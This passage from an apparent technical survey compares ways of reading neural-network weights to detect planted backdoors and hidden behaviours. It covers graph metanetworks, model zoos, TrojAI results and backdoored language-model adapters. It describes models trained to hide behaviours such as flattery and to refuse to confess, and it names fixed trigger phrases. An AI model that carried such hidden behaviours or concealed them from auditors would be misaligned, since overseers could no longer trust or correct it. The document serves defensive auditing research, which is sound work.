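These choices affect what the reader can compute easily. Lim and colleagues use a separate bias node because the equivariant weight layer updates each bias using the other biases in its layer. With a shared node, the graph reader can make the same update in one step.

Some normalisation layers also store an average μ and a variance σ² from training. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues combine these with the learned scale γ and shift β to get the scale and shift the network applies, which are γ/√(σ² + ε) and β − γμ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. LayerNorm, which is common in transformers, stores neither μ nor σ², so the graph uses its learned scale and shift directly.

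Residual edges have no weights, but without them the graph would have the wrong symmetries. A residual connection adds entry 5 of a layer's input to entry 5 of its output. If only the layer's output were reordered, entry 5 of the input would be added to a different output entry, and the result would change. The residual edges link each input entry to its matching output entry, so a reordering counts as a symmetry only if the same reordering is applied to both.

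### One round of message passing

A graph neural network works in rounds. In each round, every node collects a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and updates its own features. Each edge then updates its features using the nodes at its ends. For a node i with features v_i, and an edge with features e_ij that joins it to node j, the updates are

v_i ← f(v_i, Σ_j m(v_i, v_j, e_ij))

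e_ij ← h(v_i, v_j, e_ij).

Here m, f and h are small neural networks shared across all nodes or edges. Lim and colleagues also describe an optional set of global features that every node and edge can read. Messages can travel only forwards (from input to output) or in both directions.

This example applies the method to the small network, with simple arithmetic in place of the three neural networks. Each node starts with a label as its value: 1 and 2 for the two inputs, 3 for both hidden neurons and 4 for the output. Messages travel only forwards, and each message is the edge's weight times the sender's value. Each node adds the messages it receives to its own value. Each edge then adds the new values of its two end nodes to its weight. The columns show the same three versions of the network as in the previous section.

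| After one round | Original | Neurons swapped | Neuron 1 rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 3 + 1·1 + 2·2 = 8 | 3 + 3·1 − 1·2 = 4 | 3 + 10·1 + 20·2 = 53 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 3 + 3·1 − 1·2 = 4 | 3 + 1·1 + 2·2 = 8 | 3 + 3·1 − 1·2 = 4 |
| Output | 4 + 4·3 + 5·3 = 31 | 4 + 5·3 + 4·3 = 31 | 4 + 0.4·3 + 5·3 = 20.2 |
| Edges into hidden neuron 1 | 10, 12 | 8, 5 | 64, 75 |
| Edges into hidden neuron 2 | 8, 5 | 10, 12 | 8, 5 |
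| Edges into the output | 43, 40 | 40, 43 | 73.6, 29.2 |
| Mean of all edges | 19.7 | 19.7 | 42.5 |

Swapping the neurons also swaps their values and those of their edges, a property called equivariance. The mean of all edge values stays the same, so a reader that bases its answer on this mean is invariant to the swap. Rescaling a neuron changes the mean from 19.7 to 42.5, even though the network still computes the same function. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, though Kalogeropoulos and colleagues had already extended graph metanetworks to rescaling in 2024.

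The labels keep the reader from treating too many nodes as interchangeable. If both inputs started with the value 1, the hidden neurons would end the round at 6 and 5 whether or not the two columns of W₁ were swapped. But the swap changes the function, taking the output for x = (1, 4) from 36 to 79. With the labels 1 and 2, the swap changes the hidden values from 8 and 4 to 7 and 8, so the reader can tell the two networks apart. Interchangeable nodes share a label, and all others get different ones. In a language model, each token in the vocabulary would need its own label.

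Information moves only one step along the graph per round. After the round above, the output node has information from the weights in W₂ but not from those in W₁. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measured the effect on the small vision transformers, whose graphs are 16 steps across. A graph metanetwork with 2 rounds reached a rank agreement of 0.856 with the true accuracies. With 8 rounds it reached 0.916, and 16 rounds brought no further gain. Their hierarchical reader shortens the route by merging the nodes of each layer after the first round.

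The last step is the *readout*, which turns the features into an answer. Lim and colleagues average the final edge features and use the result to make a prediction about the whole network. For tasks that need one answer per weight, such as editing, they use each edge's own final features. A reader that scored how suspicious each neuron is could use the node features in the same way.

The two designs are more similar than they seem. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also built a version of their reader in which a layer much like that of Zhou and colleagues replaces the message-passing round at the level of individual weights. This layer updates each edge using the means of its row, its column and its whole matrix, along with the features of nearby nodes. On all three collections in which every network has the same architecture, this version's rank agreement was within 0.01 of the message-passing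 version's, and it needed less memory.

### What the proofs cover

Lim and colleagues define a symmetry of a graph as a reordering of its nodes that preserves the connections, the type of each node and any sharing of weights. They prove that every such reordering of a computation graph leaves the network's function unchanged, and that a graph metanetwork is equivariant to all of them. A designer who draws the graph correctly therefore gets equivariance without having to derive it. However, the proof that the function stays unchanged applies to computation graphs, which are the same as parameter graphs for plain fully connected networks but not for networks with convolutions or attention.

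Lim and colleagues also prove two results about *expressive power*, meaning what a reader could compute with the right parameters. On fully connected networks, a graph metanetwork can reproduce both the layer statistics baseline and the low-compute weight layer of Zhou and colleagues. This proof relies on the global features, which Lim and colleagues left out of the readers they tested.

A graph metanetwork can also carry out the target network's own computation. Navon and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks, and Lim and colleagues extended it to the computation graph of any feedforward network. In the small network, suppose the two input nodes hold the values x = (1, 1), each message is the weight times the sender's value, and each hidden node applies ReLU to the sum of its messages. The hidden nodes then hold 3 and 2 after one round, and the output node holds 22 after two,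 which are the same values the network computes when it runs on x.

This is less useful for an audit than it sounds, because a reader that can simulate the target on one input still has to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. An auditor who runs the model has the same problem. The proofs also show only that some setting of the reader's parameters could do the simulation, not that training on a few thousand examples will find that setting.

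### A graph for attention

Lim and colleagues represented attention as a simple graph, with nodes for the entries of the input, the attention vectors and the output, and edges for the weights between them. They treated these edges like those of any linear layer. In their experiments, which included transformers with two heads, they also left out the label showing which head each node belongs to.

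Such a graph has the wrong symmetries. In attention, a head's query and key entries have to be reordered together, while its value entries can be reordered separately. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that one ordinary set of edges cannot express both rules. Without head labels, the graph also lets an entry of one head swap with an entry of another, which changes what the network computes. They note that Kofinas and colleagues had treated attention the same way, and that Knyazev and colleagues corrected the problem in 2025, though this required extra nodes and edges.

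In 2026, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues published a graph construction that gives each attention head its own nodes. For a head with d_k-dimensional queries and keys and d_v-dimensional values, they build the graph as follows:

1. Add d_k key nodes and d_v value nodes for the head.
2. Connect every input node to every key node. Each edge carries two numbers, the query weight and the key weight for that pair of entries.
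3. Connect every input node to every value node, with the value weight on the edge.
4. Connect every key node to every value node of the same head. These edges carry the constant 1/√d_k and no parameter.
5. Connect every value node to every output node, with the output weight on the edge. All heads share the same output nodes.

Because the query and key weights share an edge, reordering the key nodes moves both. The value nodes can be reordered independently. The constant edges connect each head's key nodes to its value nodes, so two heads can be swapped only if both sets of nodes move together. These are exactly the reorderings that leave plain attention unchanged. Sharing edges also means the graph has slightly fewer edges than the model has parameters. For example, a vision transformer with about 21.7 million parameters has 19.8 million edges.

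Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove by induction that message passing on this graph is equivariant to all of these reorderings. Before the first round, reordering the weights only relabels the graph's features. If that is true before a given round, each node still receives the same messages under its new name, and their sum doesn't depend on their order. It is therefore also true after that round, and after any number of rounds. The proof requires the labels to be the same in every head and for every key node or value node within a head.

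That last condition would have to change for most current language models. Rotary encoding treats each entry of a query or key differently, so each key node in a head would need its own label, with the same labels repeated across heads. Grouped-query attention would need another layout, because query heads share keys and an edge could no longer hold just one query weight and one key weight. The gated MLP is easier, since its gate and up weights could share edges as query and key weights do.

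### What symmetry buys

Navon and colleagues designed an experiment that compares three of the four ways to handle symmetry described in the previous section. The targets were small networks, each trained to compute a wave a·sin(bx), and the readers had to produce a summary of the weights from which a linear model could recover a and b. Lim and colleagues list an error of 7.39 for an ordinary neural network on the raw weights, 5.65 when it also trained on reordered copies, and 4.47 when the weights were first aligned. Equivariant weight layers reduced the error to 1.39, and a graph metanetwork reduced it to 1.13.

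The gap was even wider on the networks that store pictures, which Zhou and colleagues had trained from independent random starts. On networks storing handwritten digits, their equivariant reader identified the digit correctly 92.9% of the time. An ordinary neural network was correct 14.5% of the time, or 21.0% when trained with reordered copies; guessing would give about 10%. The ordinary network fit even its training examples poorly.

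The main practical benefit for an auditor is that a reader may need fewer models to train on. This matters because every training example is itself a trained network, and backdoored examples have to be made specially. Lim and colleagues trained readers to predict the accuracy of five kinds of image classifier, including small vision transformers. The classifiers had up to 87,658 parameters. The table gives R², where 1 is perfect and a value below 0 is worse than always guessing the average.

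| Reader | 15,000 training networks | 1,500 training networks | Trained on narrow networks, tested on wider ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph metanetwork | 0.975 | 0.918 | 0.768 |
| Convolutional network on the weights as one long list | 0.957 | 0.810 | −0.134 |
| Network that treats the weights as an unordered set | 0.562 | 0.126 | 0.128 |

With plenty of examples, the reader that ignores symmetry did nearly as well as the graph metanetwork. Its score with 15,000 networks was better than the graph metanetwork's with 1,500. Built-in symmetry mattered most when examples were scarce or the test networks were wider than those in training. The experiment doesn't prove that symmetry caused the whole difference, because the readers also differ in how much of the target's structure they can use.

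The last row shows the danger of assuming too much symmetry. A reader that treats the weights as an unordered set is invariant to every reordering of neurons, but also to moving a weight anywhere else in the network, so it loses information about which neurons are connected.

A reader with the right symmetries may still not learn the property an auditor cares about. The symmetries remove one kind of irrelevant variation, but the reader has to learn the rest from its training examples. Some tasks also gain little from the connections that these designs preserve. Zhou and colleagues trained readers to predict which 5% of a network's weights to keep before that network was trained. A simplified reader that looked at each weight separately did as well as the full one. Networks thinned using the simplified reader's predictions reached 42.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.4% for those thinned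 using the full reader's. In the backdoor tests of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, a graph metanetwork with the correct symmetries did about as well as guessing on two of three attacks, both of which the layer statistics baseline detected almost perfectly.

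## Model zoos and what they can teach a reader

A reader usually learns from a *model zoo*, a collection of trained networks with known labels. The second premise requires these networks to resemble the models an auditor will judge, which depends on how researchers build the zoo.

### The first zoos

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) built an early large zoo for *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. They trained about 120,000 image classifiers with the same small architecture (4,970 weights) on four standard image sets. For each image set, they drew 30,000 random combinations of training settings, including the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the starting weights and the share of the training images to use. They labelled each network with its accuracy on test images.

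They then tried to predict this label from 56 numbers: the mean, variance and five quantiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same seven statistics for the biases. The layer statistics baseline comes from this method. A predictor built from decision trees reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993 on networks not used in training. With all 4,970 weights as input, the same kind of predictor did slightly worse, at 0.970 to 0.989.

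Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, turned the idea into a public dataset of 27 zoos with 50,360 image classifiers. Their main concern was to separate the effect of the training settings from that of the *seed*, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. They built three kinds of zoo:

- 1,000 networks with identical settings and different seeds.
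- A grid of settings, with ten random seeds at each point.
- The same grid, with the same ten seeds at every point, so that a researcher can compare two settings while holding the seed fixed.

They saved each network after every pass through the training data, usually for 50 passes, and split the networks 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets. In 24 of the 27 zoos, the networks have fewer than 11,000 parameters. The other three zoos use ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.2 million parameters. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) reports that creating the zoos took around 30,000 CPU hours. Training thousands of full language models would take far more computation, which is probably why the larger language-model collections consist of adapters.

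### Today's collections

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built four new image zoos for their 2026 paper and also used the small vision transformers released with Transformer-NFN. The TrojAI programme produced its networks in rounds, and *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes the first two rounds.

Three collections concern language models. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) released PADBench, a set of clean and backdoored adapters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released models that have hidden behaviours and do not admit to them when asked. *LoRAcles* is a collection on the Hugging Face hub for training readers that answer questions about an adapter.

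| Collection | Networks and size | Count | What varies | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 zoo | Image classifiers, 11.2M parameters | 1,600 runs, 8,000 checkpoints | Learning rate, weight decay, seed | Accuracy, robustness to corrupted images, a bound on sensitivity to input changes |
| Backdoored ResNet-18 zoo | The same | 200 networks for each of 3 attacks | Also the poisoned share, target class and trigger seed | Clean, or which attack |
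| Small vision transformers (2025) | Digit classifiers, about 20,000 parameters | 15,689 checkpoints | Training only; one architecture | Accuracy |
| Vision transformer zoo | Image classifiers, 21.7M | 728 runs, 3,640 checkpoints | Five pre-trained starting points, optimiser, other settings | Accuracy, robustness |
| Varying vision transformer zoo | Image classifiers, 2.0M to 85.9M | 1,015 runs, 5,075 checkpoints | 68 architectures, eight starting points, settings | Accuracy, robustness |
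| TrojAI rounds 1 and 2 | Image classifiers such as ResNet-50 | 1,000 and 1,104 | 3 and 22 architectures; number of classes in round 2 | Clean or poisoned, half each |
| PADBench | Adapters, mostly for language models of up to 13B | 13,300 | Base model, adapter type, dataset, attack | Clean or backdoored |
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B with merged adapters | 56 | 14 behaviours, two ways to plant them, two ways to conceal them | The behaviour |
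| *LoRAcles* | Adapters for language models of 14B to 70B | About 27,600 training rows | Documents, learning rate, training passes | Questions and answers about the documents |

The varying zoo is the only new image zoo that tests a change of architecture. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues made smaller transformers from eight public models by keeping the first layers and the largest heads and neurons within those layers, then fine-tuning the results. They reserved six architectures of familiar size and the nine largest architectures only for testing.

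To make PADBench's adapters, Sun and colleagues drew random samples from a dataset such as film reviews and fine-tuned a model on each sample. For the backdoored adapters, they poisoned 5% of the examples. The triggers are rare words like "cf", whole sentences, a grammatical pattern or a biblical style of writing. Adapters are labelled by whether their training data was poisoned, not by how well the backdoor works. On one dataset, where the backdoor is meant to produce toxic text, the attack success rate varies widely between adapters. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept the adapters with weak backdoors, since even an occasional toxic answer is a risk.

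AuditBench covers 14 broader behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each one in two ways, training an adapter either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained a second adapter to stop the model from confessing and added it to the first. Flattery shows in most answers. Other behaviours are conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to users who are Anthropic researchers. An automated pipeline ran each model on 50 scenarios to confirm that it had the behaviour.

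The labels in *LoRAcles* are more open-ended. Each row pairs an adapter with a question and an answer about the 1 to 22 web documents the adapter was trained on. One question asks for the topic in a short phrase, and another asks whether the training covered dog adoption. These rows can teach a reader to describe the subject of an update, but they give it little practice at spotting a rule that depends on a trigger.

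### What a good score can hide

Two checkpoints from the same training run can be nearly the same network, so Kalogeropoulos and colleagues keep all checkpoints of a run in the same split, as do Schürholt and colleagues. If Kalogeropoulos and colleagues had split their 8,000 ResNet-18 checkpoints at random, with 70% for training, about 99% of the test checkpoints would have had at least one other checkpoint from their run in the training set. A reader could then have done well by recognising the run.

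Separate runs can also be too similar to divide between a reader's training and test sets. Unterthiner and colleagues used one seed per combination of settings for this reason. They point to an earlier collection that had three seeds per combination and did not keep those three networks in the same set. There, the gap between training and test accuracy had a variance of about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in seed, against 10⁻³ overall, so a reader could predict most of the variation by recognising the settings. Schürholt and colleagues split by run, so networks with the same settings can still appear in both sets. AuditBench poses a similar problem, because testing whether a reader can find an unfamiliar behaviour requires holding out all four models that share it, which leaves only 52 to train on.

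The score also depends on how much the networks in a zoo differ. In Schürholt and colleagues' zoos for handwritten digits, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points when only the seed varies and 30.7 points when the settings vary too. R² compares a reader's squared error with this spread, so a reader with a typical error of one point would score 0.999 on the varied zoo and about −0.23 on the seed-only zoo. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues criticise seed-only zoos because the reader has to predict noise instead of real differences in what the networks do. The criticism is fair, but a very wide zoo makes a high R² easy to get. In Unterthiner and colleagues' zoo, the most common accuracy on three of the four image sets was around 10%, the level expected from guessing, so part of the task was to identify which networks had learned.

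A zoo whose networks differ only in random seed also limits the evaluation of a backdoor detector. If every clean network was trained with the same learning rate, the detector's measured false positive rate applies only to models trained with that learning rate.

The most serious problem arises when the clean and backdoored models come from different training recipes. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained classifiers on other networks' weights to measure how strongly they encode the training settings. Suppose a team downloads its clean models and trains the backdoored ones itself, at a higher learning rate. A reader could separate the two groups perfectly by learning rate but would be useless on anyone else's models. The recipe can also change how hard a behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated auditor investigate AuditBench's models, which had the same 14 behaviours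 under each combination of planting and concealment methods. The auditor's average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination and 22.2% for the hardest.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues deal with this by giving each backdoored ResNet-18 a clean twin with the same settings, seed and checkpoint schedule. Twins always go into the same split, and only their training images differ. This is the best control in any of these collections, but it leaves one clue unrelated to the trigger. The attacks relabel between 5% and 50% of the training images to a single target class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the target's share rises from 10% to roughly 15–55%. A reader might detect this imbalance, perhaps in the biases of the last layer, without detecting the trigger. A control group with the same imbalance and no trigger would show whether it does.

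PADBench is weak in a different way because its triggers are fixed. For film reviews and news, every adapter with a sentence trigger uses the same sentence, "I watched this 3D movie with my friends last Friday." Each dataset also has a single target answer. Sun and colleagues' detector is almost perfect on test adapters made like its training adapters, but that shows only that it can find a familiar backdoor in a new adapter.

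### Clean models that are too clean

The clean adapters in PADBench each learned an ordinary task from ordinary examples. None learned a harmless narrow rule that a customer had requested, such as adding a legal notice whenever someone names a certain product. Such a rule could look much like a backdoor in the weights, because both make a specific phrase trigger a specific response. A reader trained on PADBench cannot learn to tell them apart, so its false positive rate on adapters with requested rules could be far higher than in testing. Bulut's redirect is a rare test of this distinction, since the reader had to accept it when the brief allowed it.

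AuditBench can't measure false positives on its own, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B could serve as a clean comparison, but it has no weight update, so a reader could tell it apart by that alone. A useful control group would be adapters trained with the same methods to do something harmless.

A "clean" label means only that nobody planted a backdoor in the network. Reese and colleagues found that networks can also develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could potentially exploit these like planted triggers. A reader that flags a clean network may therefore have found a real weakness.

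The second premise is therefore only partly true. The collections now cover realistic model sizes and several ways of training, but researchers deliberately created all the backdoors and hidden behaviours in them, using known methods. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

### Is predicting accuracy evidence for auditing?

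Many weight readers are known for predicting accuracy, but a reader can excel at this and still be no use for auditing because it cannot detect any backdoor. Accuracy is an average over a set of test inputs, so a backdoor that changes the answers on a share p of those inputs changes the accuracy by at most p. If the trigger is a secret phrase that never occurs in the test set, p is zero. A clean network and a backdoored one that agree on every test input then have the same accuracy, and a perfect accuracy predictor would give them the same score.

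Accuracy prediction arguably shows at least that a reader can learn something about behaviour without running the network, and that some of what it learns carries over to new cases. Unterthiner and colleagues trained their predictor on networks for one image set and tested it on networks for another. The rank agreement between predicted and true accuracies was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the same image set. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' best reader reached 0.863 on vision transformers whose architectures were not in its training set.

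Little may carry over beyond signs that training went well. Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.918 to 0.935 from seven training settings, without using any weights. In one large group of their CIFAR-10 networks, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to separate networks that had learned from those near chance. A competently trained backdoored model will show the same signs. Accuracy is also easy to measure by running the model on labelled examples. Unterthiner and colleagues, who studied the weights to understand training, expected this to be a very strong baseline.

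*MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) allows a more direct comparison between a global property and a conditional one. Volunteers' computers trained 82,000 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, each to imitate one of five simple machines. Half of the networks are backdoored, meaning that they imitate a modified machine in which a certain sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs. All the networks have the same shape and had to reach the same low error. Standard classifiers given the raw weights identified which machine a network imitated with up to 100% accuracy. The best classifier for each machine also separated normal from backdoored networks almost perfectly on three machines, but its accuracy was only 71% on the fourth and 55% on the fifth (guessing gives 50%).

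So a small conditional change can be very visible in the weights. But the classifiers failed to find the backdoor in one of the machines, and their success at naming the machine did not predict this. Clemens does not explain the failure.

The ResNet-18 zoos give a similar result for modern readers. In Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' tests, the flat graph metanetwork predicted accuracy better than layer statistics did, with a rank agreement of 0.900 against 0.837. In the backdoor tests from the previous section, layer statistics did better for all three attacks. The metanetwork had far fewer backdoored networks to learn from, but that doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because it still led by 0.744 to 0.677 on the accuracy task when both readers had only a tenth of the training checkpoints. An auditor who chose between these two readers by their accuracy scores would have picked the worse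 backdoor detector.

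## Tests on planted backdoors: symmetry-aware networks against simple statistics

Accuracy scores are a poor guide to which reader audits better, so researchers have also tested readers on networks with planted backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a meta-model (another name for a metanetwork) on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. It correctly classified over 99% of new networks when their triggers were like those in its training set, but did less well on other triggers.

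A high score of this kind doesn't show that the task needs a neural network, because simple statistics might have done as well on the same classifiers. Testing this requires comparing both methods on the same models, and the TrojAI programme ran the largest series of such comparisons.

### How TrojAI kept its test models hidden

TrojAI ran in rounds, each built around one kind of task. For most rounds, the US standards institute NIST made three sets of networks. It published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets private. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on offline machines before posting the score. Reese and colleagues explain that the aim was automatic detection, and handing out the test models would have let people study them by hand.

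A team that submits often enough can tune its detector to a test set it never sees, and the holdout set was meant to reveal this. Programme staff checked for it in round 4, an image classification round, by running the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout sets. The detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden models in the other two sets. One team's early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones, until a later version did somewhat worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. But scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set, so for that round at least, the leaderboard was a fair measure of performance on new models made in the same way.

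The training sets were small for a neural network, with 120 to 288 models in the rounds listed in the two TrojAI tables below. Later rounds had even fewer, and some had only one clean and one backdoored model.

### SRI's symmetric networks

A team from the research institute SRI International built the programme's symmetry-aware readers. The team reasoned that an attacker could reorder a network's neurons, so a detector should ignore their order. The weight layers of Navon and Zhou, described earlier, are linear, but SRI's layers also multiply weights together, which lets them compute quantities related to a matrix's singular values.

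The derivation starts from a function of N numbers, written as a polynomial. Up to second order, a general polynomial has N² + N + 1 coefficients. If the function must ignore the order of its inputs, all the first-order coefficients have to be equal. The squares must share one coefficient c₀, and the products of two different inputs must share another, c₁. That leaves

f(x) = a + b Σx_i + (c₀ − c₁) Σx_i² + c₁ (Σx_i)².

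With 1,000 inputs, the number of coefficients falls from 1,001,001 to 4. SRI applied the same argument to matrices whose rows and columns can be reordered separately. One of the resulting third-order terms is XXᵀX, which keeps X's singular directions and cubes its singular values.

The small network from the earlier sections shows what this term adds. Its first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the entries of W₁W₁ᵀW₁ sum to 40. Swapping the two hidden neurons leaves the sum at 40. Swapping only the second neuron's two incoming weights turns its row into (−1, 3) and raises the sum to 60. The second swap changes what the network computes, but the mean, quantiles and histogram of W₁ stay the same. A reader with such terms can therefore detect a change in wiring that layer statistics miss.

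In practice, SRI rarely used this ability. The intermediate results for ten 1,000 × 1,000 matrices did not fit in 24 GB of graphics memory, so the team tried raw weights in only one round, on small networks that detect malware in PDF files. In the other rounds, its reader received a 100-bin histogram of each layer's weights and eigenvalues, so the only symmetry left to handle was the order of the layers. These entries are closer to the layer statistics baseline than to the metanetworks described earlier, and their scores provide little evidence about how much it helps to read the connections between neurons.

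The table gives AUROC scores from the final report. The last column shows the results of a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, which used layer statistics and no symmetric network.

| Round and task | Training models | SRI, layer histograms | SRI, raw weights | SRI, gradients | ICSI, layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, text tasks | 210 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
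| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| 11, image classification | 288 | 0.68 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 12, PDF malware | 120 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | – | – | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 0.98 | – | – | 0.99 |

Reese and colleagues admit that the readers in the two weights-only columns "often do not end up with leading performance", and they suggest two causes. The first is that the readers treated a network's layers as interchangeable, which is another case of assuming too much symmetry. SRI chose this design so that a detector could handle unfamiliar architectures, but it means the reader has no information about whether an odd histogram came from the first layer or the last. The second is that histograms leave out too much. In Round 12, the reader of raw weights beat the reader of histograms by 0.80 to 0.67, which supports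 the second explanation.

But ICSI scored 0.99 on the same task without using the wiring. It computed simple statistics for each layer or channel, such as the extremes, mean, median, skewness, norms, rank and largest singular values, and fed them to standard classifiers such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Processing all the models in that round took about ten minutes. The two results may not be strictly comparable, because SRI's scores come from the leaderboard and the report does not specify which set of models ICSI's come from, but this is unlikely to explain why ICSI scored 0.19 higher. This was the only round in which SRI's network read raw weights.

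SRI's scores rose when it used gradients, which measure how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The team computed them on inputs meant to set off a backdoor and summarised them in histograms as before. Switching from plain weights to gradients raised the score from 0.68 to 0.90 in round 11 and from 0.67 to 0.91 in round 12. Computing a gradient requires running the network on an input, however, so this gain supports combining weights with testing, not reading weights alone. The gain also depends on having useful inputs. In round 13, gradients were no better than guessing, possibly because the inputs failed to activate any trigger. SRI reached 0.76 in that round with a behavioural test that looked at which objects the network mistook for which others.

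### A linear classifier on the weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried something simpler on many of the same rounds. They asked whether a weighted sum of a model's parameters is enough to separate clean models from backdoored ones. Their method trains one classifier for each architecture, in five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the reference model from which all the others were fine-tuned, if there is one.
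2. Divide each weight matrix by its standard deviation.
3. Train a small classifier on each matrix alone, and keep the 25 matrices that best separate models held out from training.
4. Rank the individual weights in those matrices by how well each one separates clean from backdoored models, and keep the top 1,000.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these 1,000 numbers into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

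The subtraction matters because the second step then rescales the update instead of the whole matrix. By itself, it would not help a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount and so does not change which models a flat boundary can separate.

Steps 3 and 4 assume that a given position in the file means the same thing in every model. That isn't true of models trained from different random starts, so for these Huster and colleagues sort the entries of each matrix from smallest to largest before selecting any. Position 1 then always holds the smallest weight. They liken the sorted list to a very fine set of quantiles, so this version of the method is also a layer statistics reader. It captures the exact distribution of the weights in a layer but not which neurons they connect. In the small network, all three arrangements of W₁ above sort to (−1, 1, 2, 3).

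The next table gives AUROC on TrojAI's hidden test sets. The last column has the best score by any other method on the leaderboard at the time.

| Round and task | Standard method | Without the reference model | With sorting | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
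| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The competitors generally tailored their detectors to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same method in all six. Their method came close to the best competing result or beat it in four rounds. It also beat SRI's histogram networks by 0.96 to 0.88 in round 10 and by 0.99 to 0.68 in round 11.

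Most of these rounds suit the method. Huster and colleagues report that the rounds' vision and text models started from public pre-trained networks, so their neurons were already lined up. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever it could, because this made detection harder, but that the object detection rounds, which began with round 10, were among the first to use pre-trained models. The scores for these rounds therefore come from the easier case described earlier, where the auditor has the base model.

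The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, is a better test of what happens when models don't share initial weights. It provided 250 labelled image classifiers for each of four tasks, all trained from random weights. Without sorting, the linear method scored 0.54 on networks for handwritten digits, 0.71 and 1.00 on two sets of ResNet-18 classifiers, and 0.44 on vision transformers for traffic signs. With sorting, it scored 0.87, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. These results are the clearest evidence from any of the tests for the first premise. A reader that reacts to neuron order can fail completely on models with different initial weights. Removing the order can fix this, and here sorting did so without equivariant layers.

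Sorting hurts performance when models do share a starting point. In round 15, it lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81. Huster and colleagues suspect that it destroys useful information about which weight is which. Their round 11 results are harder to interpret. When each architecture was scored separately, sorting reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 on vision transformers, but the leaderboard score for the whole round was 0.99 with or without sorting. Huster and colleagues do not explain the difference.

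### The need for representative models

The linear method generally needs about 50 training models for each architecture. Round 9 had 210, but they covered three text tasks and three architectures, which left about 23 for each of the nine classifiers. Many of these classifiers did badly. NIST later released the hidden models from that round, and Huster and colleagues added the test set to the training data and evaluated on the holdout set. All nine classifiers then scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. More examples helped, but these text models were still much harder to classify than the image models of round 11.

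The examples also have to resemble the models under inspection. In round 13, the training and test sets had different distributions and different triggers, and the linear method did no better than guessing. The only technique that scored above 0.8 in that round used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

A detector can sometimes find backdoors with a trigger it was not trained on. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images from random initial weights, using a checkerboard as the trigger in some and a faint watermark in others. They trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. The classifiers for both triggers shared a dataset, two architectures and a training recipe, so this test changed much less than round 13 did.

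Fifty models per architecture is a heavy requirement for an auditor. Full checkpoints of 50 models the size of OLMo-2-7B would take up about 730 GB, and someone would have to train them all, plant backdoors in about half, and match a supplier's recipe closely enough for the result to be informative.

### Three attacks on ResNet-18

None of these competitions tested a full graph metanetwork. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested one on the backdoored ResNet-18 networks from the previous section, 200 for each of three attacks. BadNets puts a solid white patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of an image. Blended uses the same patch at 20% opacity, which makes it harder to see. WaNet bends the whole image too slightly for people to notice.

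The readers had to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, separately for each attack. The hierarchical readers in the table merge the nodes of each layer after the first round of message passing. GRIT is a graph transformer, a more powerful kind of graph network that uses attention. The scores are AUROC, averaged over three training runs except for the flat reader with GRIT, which was trained once.

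| Reader | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics (StatNN) | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
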